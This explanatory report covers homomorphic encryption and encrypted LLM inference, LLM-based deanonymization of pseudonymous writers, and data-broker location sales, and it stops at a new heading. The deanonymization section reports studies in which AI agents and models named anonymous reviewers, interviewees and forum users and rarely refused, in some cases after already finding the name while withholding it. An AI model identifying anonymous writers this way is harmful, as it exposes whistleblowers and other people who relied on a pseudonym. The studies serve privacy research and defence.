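Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on a message without decrypting it. The server adds and multiplies ciphertexts, and when the user decrypts the result, it matches the result of the same calculation on the plaintext. Trusted hardware, by contrast, decrypts the message inside a chip and relies on the chip to prevent anyone else from reading it.

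### Multiplying numbers without seeing them

RSA already allows limited computation on encrypted data. In textbook RSA, a simplified version, the public key is a pair of numbers, here n = 33 and e = 3. To encrypt a number, Alice raises it to the power 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33.

- Alice encrypts 2. Since 2^3 = 8, the ciphertext is 8.
- She encrypts 4. Since 4^3 = 64, the ciphertext is 31.
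- A server that knows neither number multiplies the ciphertexts: 8 × 31 = 248, which leaves a remainder of 17.
- Alice decrypts 17 with her secret key and gets 8, which is 2 × 4.

This works because 2^3 × 4^3 is the same as (2 × 4)^3. Encrypting 8 directly also gives 17, since 8^3 = 512.

The toy example is insecure. Anyone can split 33 into 3 and 11, or encrypt every number from 0 to 32 with the public key and see which one gives 17. Real RSA software adds random padding before it encrypts, which prevents this guessing but also means that multiplying ciphertexts no longer multiplies the original numbers. The toy example also can't add encrypted numbers. The ciphertexts 8 and 31 add up to 39, which leaves 6 after dividing by 33, but the encryption of 2 + 4 is 18.

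A scheme that could both add and multiply encrypted data could in principle run any program on it, because adding and multiplying single bits is enough to build all of a computer's logic. Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos raised the possibility in 1978. Craig Gentry, then a doctoral student at Stanford, constructed the first such scheme in 2009.

### Noise and the refresh that removes it

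Modern schemes hide each message under a small random error, called noise. In a simple scheme that Marten van Dijk, Gentry and two colleagues published in 2010, Alice's secret key is an odd number, say 1,001. To encrypt a bit, she takes a random multiple of 1,001 and adds a small number, the noise, which is even if the bit is 0 and odd if it is 1. To decrypt, she divides by 1,001 and checks whether the remainder is even or odd.

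| Step | Ciphertext | Remainder | Decrypts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt 1 | 7,012 | 5 | 1 |
| Encrypt 1 again | 4,011 | 7 | 1 |
| Add the two | 11,023 | 12 | 0 |
| Multiply the two | 28,125,132 | 35 | 1 |

Both results are right, since 1 + 1 is 0 when there is room for only one bit. But the remainder has grown from 5 to 35. If the server multiplies by 4,011 again, it grows to 245, and after one more multiplication it should be 1,715. That is more than 1,001, so Alice gets 714 instead, which is even, and she decrypts a 0 where the answer should be 1. Adding increases the noise slowly and multiplying increases it quickly, so the server can do only a few multiplications before the answer becomes unreliable. The numbers here are far too small for security, yet a single bit has already become an eight-digit number, which is why the method needs so much storage and computation.

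Gentry's solution, called bootstrapping, relies on the fact that decryption is itself a calculation. Alice gives the server an encrypted copy of her secret key, and the server uses it to run the decryption procedure homomorphically on the noisy ciphertext. Decryption removes the existing noise, so the server gets the same plaintext, still encrypted, with only the noise that the procedure itself added. It learns neither the key nor the message. The scheme has to tolerate the noise from its own decryption with some room to spare, and much of Gentry's work went into making decryption simple enough for that.

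Bootstrapping was slow at first. Gentry and Shai Halevi reported in 2011 that refreshing one bit took up to 30 minutes at their largest setting. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a refresh in 18.8 milliseconds on one Nvidia H100, a chip that data centres use for AI. That is almost 100,000 times faster, and a ciphertext of this kind can hold more than 30,000 numbers instead of one bit. Some of the speedup comes from the chip, which is far more powerful than a 2011 workstation.

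Most current schemes rely on structured lattices for security, and in November 2026 Anthropic's model found a theoretical quantum attack on this kind of mathematics. Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that such stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. She has an interest in the outcome because she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells homomorphic encryption, but the history of HAWK supports her argument.

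The one serious public break of the schemes themselves came in 2020, when Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed that in CKKS, the scheme most people use for AI, someone who sees a ciphertext together with its decrypted result can work out the secret key. The attack fails if the user keeps the results private, and developers can defend against it by adding extra noise to any result before sharing it.

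### Looking things up

Homomorphic encryption has reached ordinary people mainly through small searches. For example, a phone can fetch the third of four records on a server without revealing which one it wants. The phone sends encryptions of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The server multiplies each record by the matching ciphertext and adds the results. Three of the products are encryptions of zero, so the sum is an encryption of the third record, which the phone decrypts. Real systems compress the request so the phone doesn't have to send one ciphertext for each record.

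The server has to process all four records, because skipping one would require knowing that the phone didn't want it. *SoK* (Guan, 2026), a survey of more than 125 works, identifies this inability to see the data as the basic constraint on encrypted programs. They can't take shortcuts based on what the data contains, as ordinary programs can.

Apple's Live Caller ID Lookup, introduced in iOS 18 in 2024, uses homomorphic encryption. When an unknown number rings, the iPhone sends an encrypted request to a caller ID app maker's server, which returns the caller's name or a spam warning without learning who called. According to *Announcing Swift Homomorphic Encryption*, the feature uses settings strong enough to resist both conventional and quantum attacks. Only people who have such an app and turn the feature on get this protection.

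Enhanced Visual Search, which lets iPhone owners search their photos for landmarks such as the Golden Gate Bridge even when the photos have no saved location, reaches many more people. Apple's *About Enhanced Visual Search in Photos* explains that a model on the phone first determines whether a picture is likely to contain a landmark. The phone then turns that part of the picture into a list of numbers, encrypts the list and sends it to Apple, whose server compares it with an index of landmarks. To reduce computation, the phone also sends the server a plaintext label for the broad group of landmarks to search. That label reveals a little information, so Apple mixes in fake queries and sends everything through a relay that hides the user's internet address.

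Apple turned on Enhanced Visual Search without asking users. iClarified's *Apple Enables 'Enhanced Visual Search' Without User Consent, Raising Privacy Alarms* reported that the developer Jeff Johnson could find only two documents about it on Apple's website, a legal note and a research article. If the system works as described, Apple learns nothing about anyone's photos, but users had no chance to decide whether to rely on that, and hardly any could check it. Because the feature is on by default, it probably reaches hundreds of millions of people, though Apple publishes no figure.

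These tasks suit the method because they are small and can tolerate a short delay. The query is a phone number or a short list of numbers, and the server needs only a few multiplications in a row, so it can avoid bootstrapping. Users can also accept a landmark appearing a second later. In a 2025 talk, Apple's engineers said such a feature must handle tens of thousands of queries a second, with at most a few megabytes of traffic and storage. Research has continued to make these systems more efficient. *Scalable Private Search with Wally* describes an Apple system that also relies on fake queries and processed 8 million searches in 117 minutes, or about 1,100 a second.

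Running small AI models on encrypted data is feasible too. Google's HEIR is a compiler that translates ordinary code into code that works on ciphertext, so programmers don't need to understand lattices. Its lead developer reports that it can now compile four small but nontrivial models (Kun, 2026, *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*).

### Running a language model on ciphertext

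A language model mostly multiplies and adds, which homomorphic encryption allows. It also uses functions such as the exponential, which CKKS can't compute, so engineers replace them with polynomials, which need only addition and multiplication. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 is close to e^x when x is 0.1 (1.105 against 1.1052) but far off when x is 5 (18.5 against 148.4). A wider range of inputs needs a longer polynomial, which means more multiplications and more bootstrapping. Language models produce a few values far larger than the rest, and the server can't tell when they will occur. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) handles them by spreading large values across many positions, testing on sample text and leaving a safety margin.

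Speeds have improved quickly. Much recent work starts from THOR, a 2025 system by Jungho Moon and colleagues. It took about ten minutes to run BERT-Base, a 2018 model with 110 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The later results in the table use versions of Llama, an open model from Meta, with 8 billion parameters. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

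| System | Model | Chips | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| THOR, 2025 | BERT-Base | 1 Nvidia A100 | 602 seconds |
| You and colleagues, November 2026 | BERT-Base | 1 Nvidia A100 | 24.6 seconds |
| Fan and colleagues, September 2026 | Llama, 8 billion | 1 Nvidia H100 | 366 seconds to read 128 tokens |
| You and colleagues, November 2026 | Llama, 8 billion | 1 Nvidia H100 | 94.5 seconds to read 128 tokens |
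| You and colleagues, November 2026 | Llama, 8 billion | 8 Nvidia H100s | 25.3 seconds to read 128 tokens |
| Bel-0, November 2026 | Llama, 8 billion | 8 Nvidia B200s | Up to 5 seconds to start answering, then 1.7 tokens a second |

After reading the prompt, the model has to run again for every token it writes. Bel-0, from the Belgian company Belfort, does both on encrypted data, and anyone can try it on the web. De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, reports that it is more than 20 times as fast as the best academic prototypes, though it also runs on newer chips. At 1.7 tokens a second, it takes about four minutes to write a 300-word answer.

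Laurens De Poorter, Belfort's chief executive, concedes that this is much slower than the same model without encryption but doesn't say by how much. Belfort's *Current limitations* estimates that a chip shared among several users could produce 2,800 tokens per dollar, or about $357 per million tokens. In 2025, hosting companies sold unencrypted output from this model for around ten cents per million tokens, so encryption makes it roughly 3,600 times as expensive. That is consistent with the general slowdown of thousands to tens of thousands of times that IEEE Spectrum gave in March 2026, as quoted in Slashdot's *Intel Demos Chip To Compute With Encrypted Data*. By comparison, Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) found that trusted hardware added less than 1% to the response time of a large model with long inputs.

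Bel-0 also limits prompts to 128 tokens, and the prompt and answer together to 513. It couldn't summarise a busy group chat, because a hundred unread messages of 20 tokens each would be about 16 times the prompt limit. It serves one user at a time and keeps no context between questions.

The Bel-0 preview doesn't yet protect anyone's real data, because all its users share a secret key that Belfort has effectively published. They share one because the server has to store about 45 GB of special keys, including the encrypted material for bootstrapping, for each separate secret key. Testers have run Bel-0 with individual keys, and Belfort says future releases will give every user their own.

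### Splitting the data between servers instead

Secure multi-party computation reaches a similar goal by dividing the data among several computers that don't trust each other. To hide the number 42 from two servers, a user could send 87 to one and 55 to the other. Each number is random on its own, but they add up to 142, and dropping the hundreds leaves 42. Each server can add up its shares of many people's numbers, and the two totals combined give the true total. Researchers in Boston used the technique to measure the gap between men's and women's pay across dozens of employers without any employer showing its payroll to the others. But the servers must exchange messages to multiply, and a language model needs billions of multiplications, so Fan and colleagues consider the constant communication the method's main drawback. PUMA, a 2023 system, took about five minutes to produce one token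 from a 7-billion-parameter model. Multi-party computation works well for statistics among organisations that already distrust each other, but less well for a person consulting a chatbot, because the protection disappears if the servers' owners collude. A court could also order all of them to hand over their shares if they are in the same country.

### Who paid for it

Governments, above all DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded homomorphic encryption for years before any products existed. Around 2010, DARPA's PROCEED programme began paying for early software, from which universities and Duality later developed PALISADE, a widely used open-source library. In March 2020, DARPA's *Building Hardware to Enable Continuous Data Protections* (2020) announced a programme to design a dedicated chip. A year later the agency picked four teams, including SRI International (2021), which received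 $11.5 million. Route Fifty's *DARPA picks teams to bring homomorphic encryption to life* (2021) described the aim as cutting processing times from weeks to seconds. DOT&E's *DPRIVE* (2023), a Pentagon summary of the programme, gives a more exact target: running encrypted calculations at a tenth or more of the speed of unencrypted ones.

DARPA had the military's own data in mind, but its programme manager, Tom Rondeau, also cited concern about the "collection, misuse, and handling of personal information by organizations and institutions" (DARPA, 2021). European research money also went into the field. Belfort grew out of a KU Leuven laboratory whose head, Ingrid Verbauwhede, has won two European Research Council grants, according to Tech.eu's *KU Leuven spinoff Belfort unveils encrypted-compute accelerator and raises $6M* (2025).

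SRI's contract alone was worth about 70% of what Let's Encrypt's parent organisation spent from 2014 to 2020. But DARPA was paying for an unfinished technique, and after more than 15 years the whole field has given the public only private caller ID and landmark search. That looks like a poor return so far, though private investors would probably not have waited so long. The technique has also improved, from taking half an hour per bit in 2011 to running a small chatbot now. The case is a fair example of how slow and uncertain government investment in defensive technology can be.

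### Special chips against growing models

Intel, another of DARPA's four teams, showed its chip, Heracles, in February 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that it performed the basic operations of homomorphic encryption 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core Intel server processor. When Intel joined the programme, it suggested that a chip could cut processing time by a factor of 100,000, according to MSSP Alert's *Intel, Microsoft Partner for Fully Homomorphic Encryption Development*. The largest of the reported speedups is about a twentieth of that.

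Intel's Heracles chip might still meet DARPA's target on paper. If encryption makes a task 10,000 times slower and the chip makes it 1,074 times faster, the task is about nine times slower than without encryption. But that speedup is for individual operations, not whole programs, and is relative to a general-purpose processor. Language models run on graphics chips, which are far faster at this work, so the gap between an encrypted chatbot and an ordinary one would be much larger. ITdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* calls Heracles a proof of concept and notes that few people have encrypted workloads to run on it. The news site The Stack says this is because companies won't buy a service that keeps them waiting.

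Results from the last two years give the optimists a better argument, and they owe little to special chips. By July 2024 Zama, a French encryption company, had published an estimate that one encrypted token would cost about $5,000. It thought a cent per token would be economically viable, a 500,000-fold improvement, and expected encrypted AI within five years. Belfort's estimate for a shared chip is less than a twentieth of a cent per token. The two companies use different schemes and may have had different models in mind, but Zama's target has evidently been met for a small model, mostly through better algorithms on ordinary graphics chips. However, the target was lenient, since a million tokens would cost $10,000 at a cent each.

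Further gains seem likely. In *Leveraging ASIC AI Chips for Homomorphic Encryption*, Tong, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose using chips that companies already build for AI, which would spread development costs over a much bigger market. Others are changing the models. *FESC*, for example, replaces the usual design with one that handles long texts differently, and Belfort plans a 2027 model designed for encryption from the start. Belfort expects dedicated hardware to make encrypted AI cheaper by 2029 than running a model in-house. In-house models are a relatively expensive benchmark, because a company's own machines stand idle much of the time, whereas a cloud provider keeps its machines busy.

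Pessimists reply that models grow as fast as homomorphic encryption speeds up. Between 2025 and 2026, researchers went from running a model with 110 million parameters under encryption to running one with 8 billion, but Kimi K2, an open Chinese model released in 2025, already had a trillion. Newer models also generate long chains of reasoning before they answer. At Bel-0's speed, 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than an hour and a half.

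Kimi K2 takes relatively little compute for a trillion-parameter model because it uses only about 3% of its parameters for each token, choosing them according to the text. A server that can't see the text can't make that choice in the ordinary way, and the simplest solution is to compute with all the parameters. Unless somebody finds a more efficient method, the slowdown for the best models could be far worse than the 3,600 times for Llama.

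The pessimists are probably right about the best models for at least the next several years. But many private tasks, such as sorting documents or translating a letter, don't need the best model, and the overhead of encryption for a model of fixed size keeps falling. However, users can also run small models on their own computers. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 GB, or a quarter of that when compressed, and runs on a good laptop. Downloading it would take less time than uploading Belfort's 45 GB of keys, and the user's data would stay on the laptop. Encrypted AI becomes really useful when it can run models that are too large for people's own devices or that their owners won't release. Belfort is aiming for 27 and then 70 billion parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter model is too big for most laptops.

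Apple's look-ups pass this test today. A phone can't hold a caller ID company's whole database, which changes constantly, and the company wouldn't want to hand it over.

### Whom the encryption protects

Homomorphic encryption protects people from the provider they are querying, but it doesn't hide everything from that provider. Belfort says its server still sees when a request arrives, which network address it comes from and how large it is, and that users have to trust the software on their own device, which holds the key. The provider could also run a cheaper model than it promised without the user being able to tell, because the encryption keeps the data secret but doesn't prove that the calculation was right.

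Encrypting a query protects whoever sends it, but not the people in the database. Niobium (2026), which runs a cloud service for encrypted computing, offers an example program that finds records similar to an encrypted query without the server learning the query or which records matched. This helps a patient searching a medical database. But if a police force searched a company's customer records this way, the company couldn't see whom the police were interested in, or object.

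Homomorphic encryption also does not protect data that others already hold as plaintext, such as a shop's purchase records or old posts under a false name. The shop could encrypt its records, but it would hold the key and could still read them.

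## Identifying anonymous writers with language models

A post under a false name is already public, so encryption cannot hide its contents. Its author relies on how much work it takes to identify them. Someone had to read hundreds of posts, note each mention of a job, a city or a child's age, and look for a person who matched. Few writers were worth that effort. In 2026, researchers began to measure how much of this work a language model can do.

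### From ZIP codes to prose

Removing names from data has never hidden people very well. Around 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney calculated that ZIP code, date of birth and sex together are unique for 87% of Americans. Eighty years contain about 29,200 birth dates, or 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex. If the 8,000 residents of a ZIP code were assigned to those combinations at random, about 87% of them would have a unique one. Real populations are less evenly spread, and a later recalculation by Philippe Golle gave 63%. Sweeney had already used the three facts to find the Massachusetts governor's hospital record in data without names, by comparing the data with a voter list.

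In 2006 Netflix published 100 million film ratings without its subscribers' names. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that anyone who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings and their approximate dates could pick out that subscriber's record 99% of the time, even if two of the ratings were wrong. They then matched two records to public profiles on the film site IMDb. The same approach works on records of people's movements.

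Both methods needed data arranged in columns, which language models can extract from free text such as forum posts. In 2024 Robin Staab and colleagues found that models could infer from ordinary online comments where people lived, what work they did and roughly what they earned. Such details can narrow a writer down to, say, a nurse in her forties in Leeds, but they don't give her name.

### The February 2026 study

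Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could identify anonymous writers by name. In the first set of experiments, an AI agent with web search tried to identify a person from a summary of their posts. In the second, software compared two large collections of profiles to find pairs belonging to the same person. It summarised the profiles, shortlisted similar ones, compared the most likely matches more closely and gave each match a confidence score. The researchers described the agent only in outline, withholding its exact prompts and tool settings, and did not release the matching code or the processed data.

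The researchers needed people whose identities they already knew, so they found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and the agent then tried to identify each person. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no usable answer for the rest.

The software's recall, the share of findable people it identified correctly, was 67% (226 of 338). Its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 90% (226 of 251). Raising precision tends to lower recall, because software that answers only when it is almost certain makes few mistakes but misses most people.

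| Whom the agent tried to identify | People | Correct | Wrong | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 67% | 90% |
| Scientists in published interviews | 33 | 9 | 2 | 27% | 82% |
| Reddit users in academic forums | 25 | 13 | 5 | 52% | 72% |
| Reddit users discussing careers | 36 | 9 | 1 | 25% | 90% |

The scientists are the most realistic case, because they expected anonymity. Anthropic interviewed 125 of them about their use of AI and published partly redacted transcripts. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University had already proposed identities for six. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify the 33 who had talked about their past research. No scientist confirmed a match, so the researchers checked the agent's answers by hand, and the 82% figure rests on their own judgement.

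Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, which works out to at most about $6 per Hacker News user correctly named. Lermen and colleagues say the agent did in minutes what could take an investigator hours, but they didn't time any investigators. Gloire and Mitra (2026) compared people and models more directly in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*. Human researchers picked the correct author of a short scientific text from a set of experts in the same field 11% of the time, while language models did so 42% of the time.

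The matching software searched for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99% precision, it found 45.1% of them. A version of the Netflix method, adapted to compare lists of employers, cities and skills, found 0.1%. In another analysis in the same paper, also with 89,000 accounts, the new software's recall was 33%, so the exact figure is uncertain, but both results are far higher than the Netflix method's.

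People who write more are easier to identify. In a test on Reddit's film forums, the software had to match each person's comments in the main forum with their comments in smaller ones. At 90% precision, it matched 3% of those who mentioned only one film in both places and 48% of those who mentioned ten or more.

### How far the results carry

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their test profiles were easier to identify than those of careful pseudonymous writers. Someone who links to LinkedIn from a forum isn't hiding, and has probably mentioned employers and projects that a whistleblower would leave out. Those details remain after names are removed. The researchers therefore expect recall to be lower for the average account. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still be similar, since a well-calibrated system shouldn't guess more wildly about those accounts.

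But precision also depends on how many people have a true match in the pool, for the same reason that rare crimes make message scanning unreliable. In most of the matching tests, everyone had one. If only 100 of 10,000 accounts did, and the software found 45% of those matches and gave false matches for 0.5% of the other accounts, it would produce 45 right answers and about 50 wrong ones.

A user can set the software to answer only when it is more confident, which produces fewer answers. The researchers calculated that, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their system would still find about 9% of the people who had one, at 90% precision. That estimate goes well beyond their data, because the software would have to wrongly name no more than about one in a million people without a match, and they tested it on roughly 5,000 such people. Even with no mistakes in 5,000 attempts, the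 true error rate could be as high as 1 in 1,700.

The best figure for less conspicuous people comes from Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*. They examined all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews, which covered office workers and people in creative jobs as well as scientists, and verified 43 identities, or 3.4%. The number of correct identifications could be higher, because the 43 exclude correct guesses that nobody could verify. But 3.4% is far below the 27% among the selected scientists, whose published papers could be found with a search engine.

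Wen and Li also built 822 artificial interviews around real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, so that every identification could be checked. The best systems identified 47–48% of these people. Two of those systems used models that anyone can download.

### Models that recognise a writer without searching

In a newer study, *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single piece of writing, with no web search or second profile, and asked who wrote it. Their strongest evidence comes from 15,136 anonymous peer reviews written for a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so no model could have memorised the answers. One of the researchers, who had helped run the conference, did this part of the work alone, with ethics approval. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer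 for 55% of the reviews.

Fable 5.2 also found the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, while Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, found 17%. When Fable 5.2 put its confidence at 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time, so users can tell fairly well which answers to believe.

Accuracy seems to depend on how much of a person's writing was in the model's training data. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum in the past year, but only 2% of comments by people who hadn't posted there. Among the conference reviewers, it correctly attributed 76% of reviews by those it rated most familiar and none by those it rated unknown. The method is a serious threat to people who have posted a lot under their own name or a steady pseudonym, but for now a small one to people who rarely post. Deleting old posts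 doesn't help against models already trained on them.

### What Tor and anonymous credentials hide

Cryptographers have good tools for hiding who is connecting to a website. When someone visits a site through Tor, the site receives the address of the last relay instead of the visitor's. In 2023 the economist Florian Ederer and colleagues showed that a flaw in how an economics forum generated usernames let them recover the internet addresses behind 66% of its posts. For anyone who had posted through Tor, they would have recovered only a relay's address.

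Some sites admit only members or only adults. Tor alone can't prove that a visitor qualifies, but anonymous credentials can. They build on work the cryptographer David Chaum began in the 1980s, and a simple version works with the toy RSA key used earlier for multiplying encrypted numbers (n = 33, e = 3). Alice belongs to a forum that holds the matching secret exponent, 7, and wants to give each member a token that doesn't reveal which member is using it.

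1. Alice's device picks a token, 4, and a random "blinding" number, 2. It computes 4 × 2^3 = 32 and sends the forum 32.
2. The forum checks that Alice is a member and signs what it received. Since 32^7 leaves a remainder of 32 when divided by 33, it sends back 32.
3. Her device divides by the blinding number and gets 16, which is the forum's signature on 4.
4. Later, over Tor, she presents 4 and 16. The forum computes 16^3 = 4,096, which leaves 4, so it knows that it signed this token for some member.

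The forum can't tell that the member was Alice. It saw only the number 32 when she logged in, and any other valid token would also have given 32 with a different blinding number. Real systems use far larger numbers. They also scramble the token first, because otherwise anyone could pick a signature and work out a token to match it. iPhones use such tokens to show some websites that a visit comes from a genuine device, without revealing which one.

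Alice can still be identified even if both tools work perfectly. If she writes that she keeps bees, teaches chemistry and has just moved from Cork to Utrecht, readers learn those facts however the post was routed. Cryptography can limit who receives a text, but Alice wants the public to read her post.

Some services forward people's questions to AI companies without their names or internet addresses. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a company could still link these questions to users it already knew. The company could link at least one conversation for 50–75% of a group of about 30 programmers, but for at most about 10% of a much larger group of general users. At those settings, the software also wrongly matched up to 10% of people the company had never seen before to known users.

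Anonymous credentials offer some indirect protection, because a site that accepts them can let people post under a new name each time. This leaves less text under any one name, and the film test suggests that this makes matching harder. But one comment is sometimes enough to identify a prolific writer, and Pham and colleagues could regroup anonymous conversations by author noticeably better than chance, though with many errors.

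### Rewriting the text

The remaining defence is to change the words. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) compares several ways of doing this on 53 of the Anthropic interviews, all of which an AI agent had already identified. Three models then tried to identify the altered versions. The last column shows how much of the information useful to a researcher was still recoverable.

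| Method | Interviews still identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Standard software that removes names, dates and similar items | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a language model, with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite by a language model, with minimal instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| An earlier anonymiser that rewrites repeatedly | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, the researchers' own system | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
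| Differential privacy for text, strongest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

AURA uses a web-searching model to find details that could identify a person, then rewrites only the passages that contain them. The differential privacy method replaces words at random to a measured degree, and at its strongest setting it left nothing useful in the text.

AURA's rewriting did little harm to readability. In 122 comparisons, people rated its version as easy to read as the original or easier in 61%, favoured the original in 9%, and called the remaining 30% ties. The larger problem is that the rewrites lost about a quarter of the detail, and people judged only 87% of them faithful to the original. A researcher publishing a thousand interviews can probably accept that, but a nurse reporting a particular mistake on a particular ward often can't, because the identifying details are the substance of the complaint.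 AURA also works with models that run on a person's own computer, so the unedited text doesn't have to go to an AI company.

Paraphrasing helps less against models that recognise a writer. Desai and colleagues had one model rewrite texts to disguise their style. Opus 5.5's accuracy in identifying the writers fell from 16.8% to 10.4% on Reddit comments, and from about 41% to 15% on a smaller set of private peer reviews. Its accuracy on scientific papers hardly changed (34.7% to 31.4%), presumably because the subject identifies the author. Pham and colleagues found that rewriting made a negligible difference to linking chatbot conversations. Wen and Li halved average accuracy by replacing true details with plausible false ones, although several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

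Medical records may be easier to protect. In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier (2026) reports, based on a study Maier helped write, that combining many detectors of identifying details has made pseudonymising clinical notes "very safe". This may be because a radiology report describes a patient's lungs rather than their career, and little of what it contains appears on the web.

### Refusals, limits on copying, and the law

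AI companies could have their models refuse to name anonymous writers, but so far the models rarely refuse. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused fewer than 2% of the requests in the main experiments by Desai and colleagues. Models can refuse more often, since Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments in one Anthropic product and for only 14 in another. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) found that models typically refuse only explicit requests.

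When Wen and Li tested a stronger version, instructing models to respect privacy, the identification rate fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found it during its search, so the name could remain in the system's records. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can block this kind of misuse, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or searching. Companies also can't supervise a model that somebody has downloaded.

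Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit how fast anyone can collect posts, detect automated copying and restrict bulk downloads. Nobody has published a measurement of how much this would reduce re-identification. WhatsApp's cap on account look-ups stopped researchers from listing its users, but limits may work less well on a forum, which has to show its posts to readers. They also would not protect posts that others have already copied, such as the comments in the public archive used for the Reddit tests.

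The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers information about anyone who can be identified by means "reasonably likely to be used", and its preamble lists cost, time and available technology as factors in judging this. As identification gets cheaper, more supposedly anonymous text should fall under the law, including transcripts that organisations published in good faith years ago. Britain went further in 2018 and made it a crime to re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for it. That offence fits a redacted interview much better than a forum post written under a false name, because no organisation removed anything from the post.

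## Location and browsing records sold by data brokers

A phone can record where its owner goes even if the owner posts nothing online. Companies called data brokers buy such records, combine them and resell them to customers that include police forces and intelligence agencies. Gilmore (2025) dates the modern American market to around 2005, when public concern about privacy led the government to stop funding one data-search technology. LexisNexis bought the technology for more than $700 million, and the government is now one of the company's biggest customers.

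### From an app to an agency

Resch, in *Surveillance for Sale*, describes the usual route for location records.

1. A weather app, game or dating app asks for permission to see the phone's location. Many of these apps don't need it to work.
2. The coordinates leave the phone in one of two ways. A broker may pay the app's developer to include a small piece of code that sends them to the broker, sometimes even when the app is closed. Or the app offers an empty advertising space at auction, and the exchange sends many possible advertisers a description of the user, which may include coordinates, internet address and the app or website in use. Bidders who lose can still keep the description.
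3. Each record usually carries an advertising identifier, a code that the phone's operating system assigns so that advertisers can recognise the device in different apps. It contains no name, but it connects Monday's record to Friday's.
4. Wholesalers such as Gravy Analytics combine data from many suppliers. Its subsidiary Venntel sells to governments, and another company, Babel Street, has offered a search tool called Locate X. An analyst draws a boundary on a map, chooses a period, and gets a list of the devices that were there. The analyst can then follow each one backwards and forwards in time.

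Venntel advertised more than 15 billion location points a day from over 250 million devices, or about 60 per device.

Data brokers get browsing records from the same auctions and from companies that see internet traffic. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) reports that several branches of the US military bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day and in some cases includes people's browsing history. HTTPS doesn't prevent much of this trade because it doesn't hide which IP addresses communicated with each other.

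### What agencies have bought

Most of the documented purchases came to light through lawsuits, inspectors' reports and journalism. Resch lists these, among others.

| Buyer | Seller | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Customs and Border Protection (CBP) | Venntel, 2019–20 | More than $2 million |
| CBP | Babel Street, 2020 | Nearly $3 million |
| Secret Service | Babel Street, 2019 | More than $600,000 for a year |
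| FBI | Babel Street, 5,000 licences for a tool that searches social media and other open sources | Up to $27 million |
| Iowa Air National Guard | Babel Street, Locate X | Just over $35,000 for a year |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | PenLink, 2025 | $2.3 million |

The Iowa contract cost less than a tenth of what NSO charged to put spyware on one phone. A location record reveals much less than spyware does, but Locate X covered every device in its data.

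The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2023 that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had logged more than 55,000 queries of purchased location data over two fiscal years, about 75 a day. It found that CBP, ICE and the Secret Service had all broken the department's privacy rules, and that one CBP employee had used the data to track coworkers. CBP and ICE then said they had stopped buying the data. Less than two years later, ICE signed a contract with PenLink, whose Webloc tool tracks phones over time.

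The FBI made a similar reversal. In March 2026 its director, Kash Patel, told senators under oath that the bureau buys commercial data in ways "consistent with the Constitution" (FedScoop, 2026). According to The Washington Times (2026), this contradicted what his predecessor had told Congress in 2023. Patel said the data had produced valuable intelligence. Senator Tom Cotton defended the practice, while Senator Ron Wyden called it a violation of the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches.

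Nobody outside the government knows how much data it buys from brokers, and for a long time nobody inside it knew either. An official review found that the intelligence agencies didn't know how much data they were buying or what they did with it (Baumohl 2023, *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*). The agencies published their first report on these purchases in September 2026. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, wants Congress to require federal police to report their purchases too.

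Private buyers can also use these records to harm people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, alleged that a group had bought location data to track Catholic priests, and that one priest was outed and had to resign. In 2024 an investigator used a trial account on Locate X to follow a phone from a jurors' car park in New Jersey to what was probably a juror's home.

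### Four points are enough

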